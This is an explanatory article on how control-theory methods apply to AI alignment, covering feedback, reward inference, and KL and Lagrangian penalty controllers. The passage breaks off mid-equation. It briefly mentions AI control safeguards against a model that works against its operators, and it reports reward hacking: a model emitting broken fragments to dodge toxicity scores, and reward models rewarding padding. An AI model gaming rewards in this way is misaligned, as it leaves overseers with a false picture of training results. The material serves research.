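# Which mathematical tools from control theory have transferred to AI alignment research

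## What control theory offers and how a language model fits its terms

Control theory is the branch of engineering mathematics that deals with making a changing system behave as intended. It developed through work on steam engines, aircraft, power grids and chemical plants. Its central method is feedback, which means measuring what the system is doing, comparing that with what it should be doing, and correcting the difference. AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems do what people intend and avoid harm. The two goals sound alike, and many researchers have tried to apply control theory's methods to alignment. Nosrati, Tepljakov and colleagues (2026), in *When control meets large language models*, date the surge of work combining control theory with language models to 2023 and after.

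"Control" means different things in different communities, as Åström and Murray (2008) warn at the start of their textbook, *Feedback Systems*. They take it to mean the use of algorithms and feedback in engineered systems. The research area called "AI control" uses the word for safeguards, such as monitoring and restricted permissions, that should hold even if a model is working against its operators.

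### A car on a hill

Cruise control is a convenient example because its goal fits in one number. The driver sets a speed r. A sensor measures the actual speed v, a controller adjusts the throttle, and the car responds roughly according to

m · dv/dt = u − c·v − d

where m is the car's mass, u the driving force that the throttle calls up, c·v a simplified air drag and d the pull of the slope. Engineers have a name for each part. The *state* is the set of numbers that, together with future inputs, determines what a system does next; for the car alone it is just v. The *dynamics* are the rule that gives the next state from the present state and input, which here is the equation. The force u is the *input*. The slope is a *disturbance*, since it acts on the car and nobody chooses it, and the speedometer reading is the *output*.

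A *feedback controller* is a rule that chooses the input from a measurement of the system's behavior. The simplest one makes u proportional to the error e = r − v. The engine must push to hold the car's speed on a climb, but under this rule it pushes only while there is an error, so the car settles a little below the set speed. The standard fix is to add a term for the accumulated error z, giving u = p·e + q·z, where p and q are adjustable strengths. As long as any error remains, z keeps changing, so the car can settle only where the error is zero. Adding a third term, for the error's rate of change, gives a PID controller (proportional, integral, derivative). According to Åström and Murray, PID controllers are used for more than 95% of industrial control problems, though many of them omit the third term.

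Under the two-term rule, deviations from the set speed die away exactly when both roots of m·s² + (p + c)·s + q = 0 have negative real parts, which they always do when the coefficients are positive. This holds for any mass, so guaranteeing that the car settles doesn't require knowing how much it weighs. In a simulation by Åström and Murray, a car commanded to go from 25 to 30 metres per second gets there in about five seconds whether it weighs 1,000 kilograms or 3,000. Murray and Åström (2019), in *Cruise control*, work through the same problem with a nonlinear model of the vehicle.

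Control theory has tools for several kinds of problem. Stability analysis determines whether a system returns to its target after a disturbance, usually with a Lyapunov function, a quantity that falls along every trajectory as energy does in a pendulum slowed by friction. Reachability analysis determines which states a system can reach, and therefore whether some choice of actions can keep it out of a forbidden set forever. Robust control checks whether a property holds for every model within a stated error, or against the worst disturbance of a stated size. System identification uses records of inputs and outputs to build the model of the dynamics that the other tools rely on.

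All of this rests on three assumptions that the car easily meets. First, engineers know the equation of motion, or can at least bound their error about it, for example by knowing that the mass lies between two figures. If the equation leaves something out, the guarantee no longer applies. A real throttle acts after a delay, and with enough delay a large p makes the car's speed oscillate more and more widely. Second, the state is small, since the car and its controller together need only two numbers, v and z. A method that checks the state space on a grid of 100 points per variable has 10,000 cells to check for two variables and a trillion for six. Third, somebody can write the goal as a formula, such as |v − r| < 1. There is no such formula for "do not help a user deceive somebody". Researchers usually use a classifier instead, a second network trained to score text, and any guarantee then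 applies only to the score.

*Controllable AI* (Amo Alonso and Pavone, 2026) makes the optimistic argument that engineers never had a complete analytical account of a jet engine or a chemical reactor either, but controlled them by sensing a few relevant quantities and correcting them through feedback. Feedback does often work on systems that nobody fully understands, but the argument is weaker for guarantees. The proof for the car tolerated an unknown mass because everything else in the equation was fixed.

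### What a language model computes

A language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to every possible next *token*, which is a word or fragment of a word. Software splits the prompt into tokens and turns each one into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, an operation called attention brings information from earlier positions into the current one. The layer computes a *key* from every token, which describes the information that token contains, and a *value*, which carries the information. It also computes a *query* from the current token, then adds up the values, weighting each by how well its key matches the query. A second operation transforms each position's vector separately. Both operations add their results to the position's existing vector rather than replacing it. The vectors computed between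 input and output are the network's *activations*.

After the last layer, the vector at the final position yields a score s(i) for each token i in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by dividing exp(s(i)) by the sum of exp(s(j)) over all tokens j. The program draws one token from that distribution, appends it to the text and runs the stack again on the longer text. Often, only some tokens are eligible for the draw. *Deep learning from a control vantage point* (Rodríguez Abella, Silvestre and colleagues, 2026) describes two common restrictions, which keep either a fixed number of the most probable tokens or the smallest group whose probabilities add up to a chosen total.

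What each layer does depends on its *weights*, and a modern model has between a billion and a trillion of them. Training sets the weights in stages. The model first learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text, then learns from a smaller set of example answers. The stage that matters most for alignment is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. People compare pairs of answers, a second network called the reward model learns to predict their judgements, and an algorithm adjusts the language model's weights to favour answers that the reward model scores highly. A penalty keeps the model close to its starting point. For a given answer, the penalty is proportional to log(π/π₀), where π is the probability that the model now gives that answer and π₀ is the probability that it gave that answer before RLHF.

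Training a language model with a reward model can be described as a control loop. In Rodríguez Abella and colleagues' version, the language model is the plant (the engineer's word for whatever is under control), the reward model supplies the feedback signal, and the learning algorithm updates the plant. This describes training well enough, but once training ends, the weights stay fixed and the loop no longer measures an answer and corrects it. Amo Alonso and Pavone make this their main case for acting on the model while it runs. They argue that what counts as safe depends on the user, the task and the surroundings, and that no training procedure can list all of those in advance, so changes to the weights cannot by themselves certify behaviour. A trained model does respond to context, often well, but certification requires a proof that it will, and training doesn't provide one.

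### Where time runs

To treat a language model as a dynamical system, one has to decide what counts as a step of time. Amo Alonso and Pavone, whose framework is unusually thorough, find four kinds of step inside a running model and treat the updating of weights as a slower loop around them. Setting aside the finest of the four, the mixing of positions within a single layer, the choices look like this:

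| Time runs over | State | What a designer can vary | Size of the state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layers | The activations of all tokens at the current depth | A correction added to the activations | Fixed during one pass |
| Tokens | The text so far | The prompt, or which tokens the program may draw | Grows at every step |
| Dialogue turns | The conversation, plus whatever is at the other end of it | The next message | Grows, and partly hidden |
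| Training steps | The weights and the optimiser's memory | Data, step size, penalties | Fixed, and at least in the billions |

Treating layers as time steps gives the tidiest system, because the state keeps its size and each layer maps it to the next. But each layer has its own weights, so the dynamics change at every step, and the system runs for only a few dozen steps. Amo Alonso and Pavone concede that these maps are too high-dimensional and nonlinear for the tools that work on linear systems. They recommend activation steering, which adds corrections to the activations, over analysing the uncorrected dynamics.

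The short horizon also makes classical stability theory harder to apply, because that theory is largely about where a system ends up eventually. Rodríguez Abella and colleagues review theorems on simplified versions of the transformer, the attention-based design just described, in which the vectors of all the tokens converge to a single point as the number of layers grows without limit. To test whether real models do the same, researchers repeatedly fed the last layer's output back into the first layer of two small models, GPT-2 XL and GPT-Neo 2.7B, using 100 random prompts of 200 tokens each. The vectors lined up even when the weights were random, so the theorems do describe something in the architecture. When the reviewers passed the opening sentence of their own article through GPT-2 XL, one pass gave varied words, but after four passes every position decoded to the word "The". In ordinary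 use, however, the vectors go through the layers only once per token, which is well short of the limit that the theorems are about.

Counting steps in tokens comes closer to what people care about, because the text is what does good or harm. Nosrati and colleagues define each step as adding a token to the end of the sequence. If an outside controller supplies a token, that one is added; otherwise, the model samples one. The exact state is then the entire sequence, which is awkward because it gets longer with every step.

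In practice the program also stores the sequence in a second form, the key-value cache, which holds the keys and values of all earlier tokens so that the program doesn't have to recompute them at every step. In GPT-2 XL, each of the 48 layers stores a key and a value of 1,600 numbers per token, so each token adds 2 × 48 × 1,600 = 153,600 numbers to the cache. A full window of 1,024 tokens comes to about 157 million numbers, compared with two for the car.

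The state's growth adds to the difficulty caused by its size. A stable system returns to its target state after a push, which is impossible if the state gains entries at every step. Even measuring the distance between the states at step 10 and step 500 requires first choosing a fixed-length summary of the state.

So researchers choose a summary of the state. *Chaos in reason* (2026) follows the newest token's activation at one fixed layer from step to step, which it calls a horizontal trajectory. It separately follows a single token's activation up through the layers, which it calls a vertical trajectory. The horizontal trajectory has a fixed dimension, so researchers can measure how quickly two nearby runs diverge. In control theory, however, the newest token's vector would be an output, not a state, because it does not determine the next vector on its own. The next vector also depends,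 through attention, on the rest of the cache, so two conversations could have the same newest vector and then diverge.

State-space models such as Mamba, whose design comes partly from control theory, avoid the problem by compressing the past into a fixed-size memory that each token updates, but they lose some detail from distant text. A standard transformer has no exact equivalent with a fixed-size memory. Amo Alonso and Pavone report that reproducing the exponential in its attention step with a linear readout would require an infinite-dimensional memory.

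*GenCtrl* (2026) takes the dialogue turn as its step. The user's messages are the inputs, and a readout function turns each reply into the quantity of interest, which can be as simple as the reply's length. This approach doesn't require looking inside the model, but it leaves half of the feedback loop outside the model. If c(n) is the context at turn n and a(n) is the model's action, then c(n+1) = ψ(c(n), a(n)), where ψ is the world's response, which is unknown and only partly visible. It is also not settled which side is the controller. In Amo Alonso and Pavone's scheme, a person in a chat acts as the controller of the model, while a model that drives a robot acts as the controller of its surroundings.

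Over training steps, the dynamics are gradient descent, θ(t+1) = θ(t) − η∇L(θ(t)), where θ is the weights, L is the loss to be reduced and η is the step size. Strictly, the state also includes any values the optimiser stores between steps. The widely used Adam method keeps two running averages for every weight, which triples the number of state variables.

A guarantee on one of these timescales does not carry over to another. For example, a controller may keep an activation within a chosen range at layer 20, but that guarantee covers only a single forward pass. The content of a finished paragraph depends on hundreds of passes, usually with a randomly sampled token after each.

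Even so, the translation can help explain a model's behavior before it yields any theorem. During pretraining, a model predicts the next token of existing text, but in use it has to continue text it generated itself. Amo Alonso and Pavone point out that control engineers know this mismatch from system identification, where a model fitted to data recorded without feedback can look accurate but be arbitrarily poor once it operates inside a feedback loop. This is a good explanation of why small early errors can compound in generated text. Control theory also provides conditions on the data and an analysis of the errors, but Amo Alonso and Pavone know of nobody who has applied these to a system like a language model.

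### Two older borrowings

Control theory and machine learning shared methods long before alignment was a research field. The clearest case is backpropagation, the algorithm that computes how each weight in a network should change. If we treat layers as time steps and weights as control inputs, training becomes the optimal control problem of choosing inputs that steer the state to where the final loss is smallest.

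A plain network has layers z(k+1) = σ(W(k)z(k)), where σ is a fixed nonlinear function applied to each coordinate. For a single training example, Rodríguez Abella and colleagues attach a multiplier λ(k) to each layer's equation, as in any constrained minimisation, and set the derivatives to zero. At the last layer, ℓ, this gives λ(ℓ) = −∂L/∂z(ℓ). For earlier layers, λ(k) = W(k)ᵀD(k)λ(k+1), where D(k) is a diagonal matrix holding the slopes of σ. The gradient for the weights W(k) is then −D(k)λ(k+1)z(k)ᵀ. These equations give backpropagation, which computes z in a forward pass and λ in a backward pass, moves the weights a step downhill, and repeats.

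Kelley published the method for optimal control in 1960, according to Amo Alonso and Pavone, and others rediscovered it for neural networks decades later. Since they had to rediscover it, "kinship" is probably a safer word than "transfer". The method does not provide a strong guarantee. Its equations are necessary conditions for an optimum, which a mediocre set of weights can also satisfy, and they don't predict how the trained network will behave on inputs outside its training data. They also describe open-loop design, in which the weights, once chosen, stay the same regardless of the activations.

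Reinforcement learning descends more directly from control theory. In the 1950s Richard Bellman developed dynamic programming, which breaks a long control problem into one-step comparisons. The value of a state x is the best available sum of the immediate reward and the value of the next state, V(x) = max over u of [r(x, u) + V(f(x, u))], where u is the action and f is the dynamics. Solving this equation requires knowing f. Nosrati and colleagues trace the term "reinforcement learning" to work on adaptive control and pattern recognition in the 1960s, and single out Q-learning, from 1989, as a milestone because it learns values from experience without a model of the dynamics. When the states fit in a table, Q-learning provably converges to the optimal values, provided that it keeps trying every action in every state and its step sizes shrink at a suitable rate. That proof no longer applies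 when a neural network replaces the table. RLHF is even further from Bellman's method. In the form that Amo Alonso and Pavone give, it scores a whole answer once and adjusts the weights accordingly, without assigning a value to each step.

The histories of backpropagation and Q-learning suggest that "has it transferred?" is too coarse a question. Backpropagation trains practically every neural network in use, but the theorem behind it guarantees little. Q-learning's proof is sound, but only for problems far smaller than the ones people now worry about. Four narrower questions are more useful. Does anyone in alignment research use the tool, rather than just cite it? Does it outperform methods that don't come from control theory? Does its guarantee still hold for a large learned model, or does it then apply only to a classifier's score? How large was the system it was shown to work on? Size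 matters because a proof for a simulated pendulum with two state variables is weak evidence about a model with eight billion weights.

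## Inferring goals from behaviour: from inverse optimal control to reward models

Dynamic programming computes the best behaviour for a given reward. Alignment researchers usually face the reverse problem. They can watch people act, or ask which of two answers people prefer, but nobody can write down the reward behind those choices. In 1964, Rudolf Kalman posed a simpler version of this problem in control theory when he asked which cost functions a given controller minimises.

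### Kalman's question

Kalman took a linear system with one input and a fixed linear controller, and looked for every quadratic cost under which that controller is optimal. For the car on a flat road, let x be the deviation from the set speed and u the extra force beyond what holds that speed, so that m·dx/dt = u − c·x. The controller is u = −k·x. Suppose its designer picked k to minimise the integral over time of q·x² + u², where q is the importance of speed errors relative to effort. The inverse problem is to find q from k.

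If P·x² is the lowest cost still to come from deviation x, Bellman's argument requires the smallest value over u of

q·x² + u² + 2P·x·(u − c·x)/m

to be zero. The minimum is at u = −(P/m)·x, so k = P/m, and substituting back gives q = k² + 2ck. An observer who knows the drag and measures k can compute exactly how much the designer cared about speed errors, without even knowing the mass.

We get a single answer partly because we set the weight on effort to 1; multiplying both weights by ten would give the same controller. The car also has only one state variable. With two, such as the speed and the accumulated error, the observer sees two gains, but a quadratic cost on the state has three weights (one for each square and one for the product), so many different costs fit the same gains.

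Some controllers are not optimal for any cost. If k is slightly negative, the controller pushes the car the wrong way, though drag still brings it to the set speed eventually. The formula then gives a negative q, which would reward speed errors. Kalman's general test requires that, for a stable controller on this car, |1 + k/(c + imω)| be at least 1 at every frequency ω, where i is the square root of −1. An observer can therefore discover that a controller was not optimal. Engineers also asked Kalman's question about people. They assumed that a person operating a manual control was minimising some cost, and tried to compute it.

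### Learning from demonstrators

Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, posed the problem for Markov decision processes. In the simplest case, such a process has a finite list of states, known probabilities of moving between them under each action, and a reward R for each state, with a discount γ that makes later rewards count for less. Given a policy, which is a rule for choosing an action in each state, they characterised every R that makes the policy optimal. Write P for the matrix of transition probabilities under the observed policy and P(a) for the matrix when the agent takes action a instead. The condition is

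(P − P(a))(I − γP)⁻¹R ≥ 0 for every action a.

The product (I − γP)⁻¹R gives the long-run value of each state, so the policy's action must lead to states that are, on average, at least as valuable as those reached by any other action.

Parr (2024) notes in the lecture slides *Learning From Observing Behavior* that R = 0 always satisfies this condition, because every action is optimal when all rewards are zero. Unlike Kalman's test, this one can therefore never reject the assumption of optimality. Ng and Russell chose among the solutions by favouring rewards under which the observed policy outperforms the alternatives by a wide margin. They also added a penalty that, as The Gradient's *Learning from humans* explains, leaves the reward at zero in most states. Linear programming solves the resulting problem efficiently, but these preferences came from the researchers, and the observed behaviour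 doesn't support one solution over another.

It is less clear how much of this came from Kalman. Ng and Russell's abstract motivates the problem with apprenticeship and natural systems, and does not mention control. The connection was explicit by 2010, when Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey presented a method for "statistically framing inverse optimal control". Levine and Koltun's *Continuous Inverse Optimal Control with Locally Optimal Examples* (2012) treats inverse optimal control and inverse reinforcement learning as two names for the same problem. For the years before 2010, we can safely say only that researchers in the two fields asked the same question.

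*Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) shows that a learner can perform nearly as well as an expert without identifying the expert's true reward. Suppose the reward is w·φ(s), where φ(s) is a list of features of the state and the unknown weights w have length at most 1. A policy's expected discounted reward is then w·μ, where μ is its expected discounted sum of features. If the learner's μ is within ε of the expert's, their expected rewards differ by at most ε, whatever w is. This guarantee holds only in the environment where the learner trained, and only if the engineer chose features that capture what matters.

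These methods work best with a near-optimal demonstrator. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) says that most researchers moved on to maximum-entropy methods, which assume that a person chooses a course of action with probability proportional to the exponential of its value. Ziebart and colleagues extended this approach to settings where information arrives step by step. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes the demonstrator in their version as maximising return plus a bonus for randomness. Under this model, zero reward predicts random behaviour, so it no longer explains somebody with clear habits. Economists had already been fitting the same probabilistic model, which they called dynamic discrete choice. *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, by Ramachandran and Amir,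 represents the ambiguity by computing a probability distribution over rewards instead of a single answer.

In 2016 Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues reformulated the problem as cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, a game in which a human and a robot both receive the reward r(s, a, b; θ), where s is the state, a the human's action and b the robot's. Only the human knows θ. Because they share the reward, the human has a reason to teach the robot, perhaps by taking a roundabout route that shows it more than the efficient one would. The robot needs only the current state and its beliefs about θ to act well, much as an engineer estimates a hidden quantity and feeds the estimate to the controller. But planning over beliefs takes a lot of computation even in small problems. RLHF in its usual form fits one reward to comparisons that people have already made, without the game or the beliefs.

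### The reward model's other ancestor

A reward model assigns a score r(x, y) to answer y for prompt x. It assumes that a person prefers y to y′ with probability

σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)).

A score difference of 1 gives a 73% chance that the person prefers the higher-scoring answer, and a difference of 2 gives 88%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. Developers may later refine the reward model with new comparisons of the updated language model's answers, as *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) describes.

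The formula is the Bradley-Terry model, which statisticians introduced in 1952 to rank items from paired comparisons, twelve years before Kalman's paper. It resembles maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning because both turn values into probabilities by exponentiating them, but it has no dynamics and no demonstrator who plans ahead. *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models* (2025) distinguishes inverse reinforcement learning, which uses demonstrations, from RLHF, which uses preferences. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) groups both under inverse reinforcement learning. That grouping is reasonable, but it is weak evidence of where reward models came from. Reward models and the control-theory work share the plan of inferring a reward and then optimising it, but the equation for reward models comes from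 statistics.

### Several rewards for one commuter

A commuter with a discount factor of γ = 0.9 can get to work by taxi or bus. The taxi takes one step, with reward 5. The bus takes two steps, with a change at an interchange, and each step has reward 2, for a discounted total of 2 + 0.9 × 2 = 3.8. She takes the taxi, but many other rewards would explain the same choice.

Multiplying every reward by 10 makes the taxi worth 50 and the bus 38, so she still takes the taxi. Adding a constant to every step doesn't change her choice if the steps never end, because a constant of 1 adds 1/(1 − γ) = 10 to both totals. But it can change her choice if the rewards stop when she arrives. Adding 2 to each step makes the taxi worth 7 and the bus 4 + 0.9 × 4 = 7.6, because the bus trip has two steps and the taxi trip has one.

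Potential-based shaping adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′, where Φ is any function of the state that is zero at the destination. Let Φ be 4 at the interchange and 0 elsewhere. The first leg of the bus journey now earns 2 + 0.9 × 4 = 5.6 and the second earns 2 − 4 = −2, but the total is still 5.6 − 0.9 × 2 = 3.8. Along any route the added terms cancel, apart from −Φ at the starting point, which is the same for every route. Someone who looked at the rewards one step at a time would wrongly conclude that the commuter values reaching the interchange. The spare weights in Kalman's problem reflect the same effect in continuous time. Once the weight on effort is fixed, any two cost functions that share a controller differ by the rate of change of some function of the state.

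The ambiguity is more troublesome when outcomes are uncertain. Suppose there is also a train that is on time half the time, and the commuter values arriving on time at 8 and arriving late at 0. The train is worth 4 on average, so she takes the taxi. If the two values are swapped, so that she wants to be late, the average is still 4 and she still takes the taxi. Her choices therefore cannot distinguish the two rewards, however long we observe her. But if the railway becomes 90% punctual, the train is worth 7.2 under the first reward and 0.8 under the second, and the two rewards lead to different behaviour.

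### What the data can settle

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) shows what each kind of data leaves undetermined about the reward function, assuming unlimited data and a finite environment.

| Data | What remains undetermined |
|---|---|
| All the optimal actions in every state | Any change that keeps exactly those actions optimal |
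| The action probabilities of a noisily rational demonstrator | Shaping, and swaps like the one with the train |
| Noisy comparisons of whole trajectories | Shaping with the same Φ at every starting state, and the reward of steps nobody can reach |
| Noisy comparisons of any fragments of trajectories | Only the reward of impossible steps |
| Error-free comparisons of any fragments | Scale and impossible steps at least, and in some environments any change that keeps the order of the rewards and keeps zero at zero |

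Noisy comparisons reveal more than error-free ones because they show the size of the difference in reward between two options, as well as which is better. If a person picks the better option 73% of the time, the Bradley-Terry formula puts the difference at 1. This depends on people making mistakes in exactly the way the formula assumes, with a known level of noise. If the noise level is unknown, the scale of the rewards can't be determined, because doubling both the rewards and the noise would produce the same data.

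The ambiguity often doesn't matter if the only aim is to act optimally in the same environment. Most of these sources determine the reward well enough for that, although error-free comparisons do not when outcomes are random. A change of environment is a bigger problem. Skalse and colleagues prove a general form of the train example, showing that wherever the new dynamics differ from the old, a reward that fitted the old data perfectly can have any average value. The proof requires rewards that depend on where an action ends up, as the train's does. It covers every data source that one could compute from the long-run values of actions, including optimal and noisily rational demonstrations.

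All of these results assume a model of human choice. Armstrong and Mindermann ask what happens without one. They split behaviour into a reward R and a planner p, which turns a reward into a policy and so contains all of a person's skill and bias. Even an observer who knows the policy π completely can't infer the reward from it alone, because for every R there is a planner p with p(R) = π. The commuter may want to be on time and plan well, or she may want to be late and always choose the actions that serve that goal worst. Watching her in more cities doesn't help, because both accounts predict the same behaviour everywhere.

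Armstrong and Mindermann show that a preference for simpler accounts does not single out the sensible one. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that describes the planner and reward together. Reversing the signs of both takes almost no extra code, so the perverse account is about as simple as the sensible one. An account in which the commuter wants nothing and takes taxis regardless is among the simplest. They also argue that the account most people would endorse is more complex than these, because it has to spell out human biases in detail. That last step is a conjecture, and all the comparisons assume a reasonable programming language. The sign reversal is still enough for their main conclusion, which is that observation has to be combined with what they call normative assumptions about how people's behaviour relates to what they want.

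People infer one another's goals from behaviour all the time, so they presumably share some assumptions about how the two are related. The Bradley-Terry model assumes that people choose the better option more often than not. This is often true, but people make systematic errors as well as random ones. If raters reliably prefer longer answers that are no better, a reward model trained on their choices will score answers higher for length, as if people wanted it.

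Before fitting a model of a system's dynamics or goal to data, an engineer would want to know that different parameter values produce different data, that the experiment varies conditions enough to expose the difference, and that the true system is among the candidates. Reward learning can partly meet the first two conditions. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch) shows that demonstrations from a noisily rational agent in sufficiently different environments determine its reward up to a constant. The third condition is harder to meet because it requires a correct model of human error, and Armstrong and Mindermann's result means that behaviour alone cannot supply one.

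### Recovering the reward of a trained language model

Researchers can test reward inference on language models by training a model on a reward they choose, then checking whether they can infer that reward from the model's behaviour.

*Insights from the Inverse* (Joselowitz, Majumdar et al., 2024) trains two small language models, with 70 million and 410 million parameters, to avoid toxic text by using a toxicity classifier as the reward, then tries to recover that reward from their outputs. It treats the trained models' outputs as expert demonstrations and the original models' outputs as inferior ones, and fits a linear reward on the activations that scores the expert demonstrations higher. The recovered rewards separated toxic from non-toxic sentences with 84.15% accuracy for the smaller model and 88.52% for the larger, slightly better than the classifier itself. A faithful copy would also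 reproduce the classifier's mistakes, so the fitted reward may have learned to detect toxicity in general rather than what these models were rewarded for.

Retraining on the recovered reward gives a more direct test. For the smaller model, the original training had cut the probability of toxic output from 12.38% to 6.71%, and the recovered reward cut it to 6.15%. For the larger model, the original reward had little effect, cutting the probability from 23.65% to 22.16%, and the recovered reward cut it to 22.29%. The ambiguity also appeared in practice when fitting the smaller model's reward produced eight versions that classified about equally well but scored the same kinds of text quite differently. Joselowitz and colleagues count this as a strength because a developer can choose the version that suits the task, but it is a drawback for an auditor who wants to know what a particular model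 was trained for.

Two follow-ups from overlapping teams try to narrow the range of answers. *Learning from Failures* (Patel, Bou and colleagues, 2025) concentrates on the pairs that the recovered reward ranks wrongly or almost equally, and reports better results than earlier inverse methods on the same kind of detoxification task. *The Alignment Auditor* (Bou, Patel and colleagues, 2025) returns to the Bayesian approach, using models of up to 8 billion parameters. It places a probability distribution over the weights of a linear reward and updates that distribution in five rounds, using the Bradley-Terry formula for the probability that the trained model's output is the better one.

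The log-determinant of the distribution's covariance, which falls as the distribution narrows, measures the remaining ambiguity. On a model with a billion parameters, it was −196 after a single round of inference and −897 after sequential updates. If the reward has one weight for each of the 2,048 entries in that model's vectors, the average spread per weight fell by only about 16%. Accuracy was similar in both cases. A narrow distribution shows only that little uncertainty remains within the method's own linear model. Retraining with the inferred rewards gave better evidence. With the first-round reward, the model produced broken fragments that avoided toxic words, an example of reward hacking, in which a model scores well without doing what the score was meant to measure. Rewards from later rounds reduced toxicity about as well as the original reward. On the harder task of recovering a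 reward for helpfulness, pairwise accuracy was only 0.725 with the billion-parameter model and 0.729 with the 8-billion one.

Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR³*, start from a formula for the ideal result of RLHF. If π₀ is the model before training and β is the strength of the penalty for moving away from it, the trained model's probability of answer y to prompt x is

π(y|x) = π₀(y|x)·exp(R(x, y)/β)/Z(x),

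where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to one. Rearranging gives R = β·log(π/π₀) + β·log Z(x). The last term is a constant for each prompt, which is what potential-based shaping amounts to when there is only one step. Anyone with access to both models' probabilities could compute the first term directly, up to the factor β, provided that training really reached the ideal. Beigi and colleagues assume that an auditor can only sample answers. They therefore train a separate network to pick out the trained model's answer from a set in which the other four come from the original model.

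They tested this on Llama-2-7B with five known reward models. The rank correlation between the recovered and true rewards ranged from 0.81 to 0.89, although the paper's introduction gives it as at least 0.89. When they trained new models on the recovered rewards, GPT-4 preferred the new model's answers to those of the model under audit in 45.8% to 49.2% of comparisons, where 50% would mean it preferred neither overall. Direct preference optimisation, a standard method that trains on preferences without a separate reward model, did slightly better, at 49.6% against 48.1%.

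The inverse method produces a separate reward function that researchers can analyse, although it is not the best way to copy a model's behaviour. Beigi and colleagues broke their reward function down into features and found 22 associated with padding answers, including restatement and unnecessary caveats. In a separate test where they knew the true reward, penalising the suspect features cut the gap between the score that training optimised and the true reward from 1.86 to 0.41, compared with 1.08 for the best competing method. But they needed roughly 100 to 500 already recognised examples of reward hacking to find the suspect features, so the method is poorly suited to finding kinds of hacking that nobody has anticipated.

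## Feedback controllers that adjust penalties during training

A reward model learns from answers similar to the original language model's, so its scores become less reliable as training moves the language model away from that starting point. RLHF limits this movement with a penalty on log(π/π₀), but nobody knows in advance how strong the penalty should be. One solution is to treat the penalty's strength as a control input and adjust it during training according to how far the model has moved. Related methods adjust a penalty on harmful behaviour in the same way.

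### Holding a model near its starting point

The usual measure of how far a tuned model π has moved from the original model π₀ is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of log(π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)) over answers y that the tuned model generates. KL is zero if the two models are identical, and it is measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. At 6 nats, the tuned model is typically about e⁶ ≈ 400 times as likely as the original to produce the answers it generates, which is a factor of only 1.28 per token over a 24-token answer.

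Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, trained a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2 to continue passages from books in a chosen style. The penalty was the usual β·log(π/π₀). Runs with the same β but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different KLs, which made them hard to compare. In some experiments they therefore chose a target KL and let β vary:

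e(t) = (KL(t) − target)/target, clipped to between −0.2 and 0.2

β(t+1) = β(t)·(1 + 0.1·e(t))

Suppose the target is 6 nats, as it was for vivid description, and the measured KL is 9. The relative error is 0.5, which the rule clips to 0.2, so β rises by 0.1 × 0.2 = 2%. Because of the clipping, β never changes by more than 2% in a step, and doubling it takes at least 35 steps. A full run of two million samples, in batches of 1,024, has about 1,950 steps.

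Ziegler and colleagues call this a "log-space proportional controller", but in the terms of the cruise-control example it is an integral one. A proportional rule would compute β from the present error alone, so β would return to its initial value whenever the error vanished. Here each step starts from the previous β. Since log(1 + z) ≈ z for small z,

log β(t) ≈ log β(0) + 0.1·[e(0) + e(1) + … + e(t−1)].

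The *change* in log β is proportional to the error, which explains the name, but log β itself accumulates the error. As with the car, the system can therefore settle only where the error is zero, and nobody has to work out the required β beforehand. In *Lecture 10* of a course on training language models, Lambert notes that runs with different seeds then reach the same KL. Ziegler and colleagues wanted this, but they do not report whether an adjusted β gives better models than a fixed one. For their summarisation tasks, they fixed β at 0.03 or 0.1.

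Integral control also reacts late. β keeps rising as long as KL is above the target, even if KL is already falling. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Advantage-Induced Policy Alignment* (2023), a model trained under adaptive control began to lose reward partway through the run, because it had moved so far from the original that the penalty dominated. The controller seems to have responded too slowly, although the experiment did not rule out other causes.

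A KL target also doesn't detect errors in the reward. During Ziegler and colleagues' project, a single coding error flipped the signs of both the reward and the KL penalty. Training then pushed the model towards the lowest-rated content while keeping it close to natural language. Labellers had instructions to rate sexually explicit text very low, so the model soon produced only that, in fluent prose, while the researchers slept. Without the penalty, it would probably have produced gibberish.

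### Lagrange multipliers and why they oscillate

In constrained reinforcement learning, an agent collects a cost as well as a reward, for example one unit of cost each time a robot hits an obstacle. Training should maximise the expected reward J(θ) over the weights θ while keeping the expected cost J_C(θ) at or below a limit d. The standard approach combines the two in one expression,

L(θ, λ) = J(θ) − λ·(J_C(θ) − d), with λ ≥ 0,

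and looks for the point where θ maximises L and λ minimises it. The number λ is the Lagrange multiplier. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes it as a learned price for violating the constraint. The derivative of L with respect to λ is −(J_C − d), so a small downhill step for λ, with step size K, is

λ ← max(0, λ + K·(J_C − d)).

The penalty multiplier λ rises while the cost is over the limit d and falls while it is under. Apart from the floor at zero, λ equals its starting value plus K times the sum of all past differences between the cost and the limit. *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) pointed out that this familiar update is integral control. The paper treats the agent's weights as the state, λ as the input, the measured cost as the output and d as the set point.

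We can see the consequences in a system with one variable. Let x be the excess cost, J_C − d. Suppose that learning for reward pushes x up at a constant rate a, that x meets some resistance c·x, and that the price pushes it down:

dx/dt = a − c·x − λ and dλ/dt = K·x.

Differentiating the first equation and substituting the second gives

d²x/dt² + c·dx/dt + K·x = 0,

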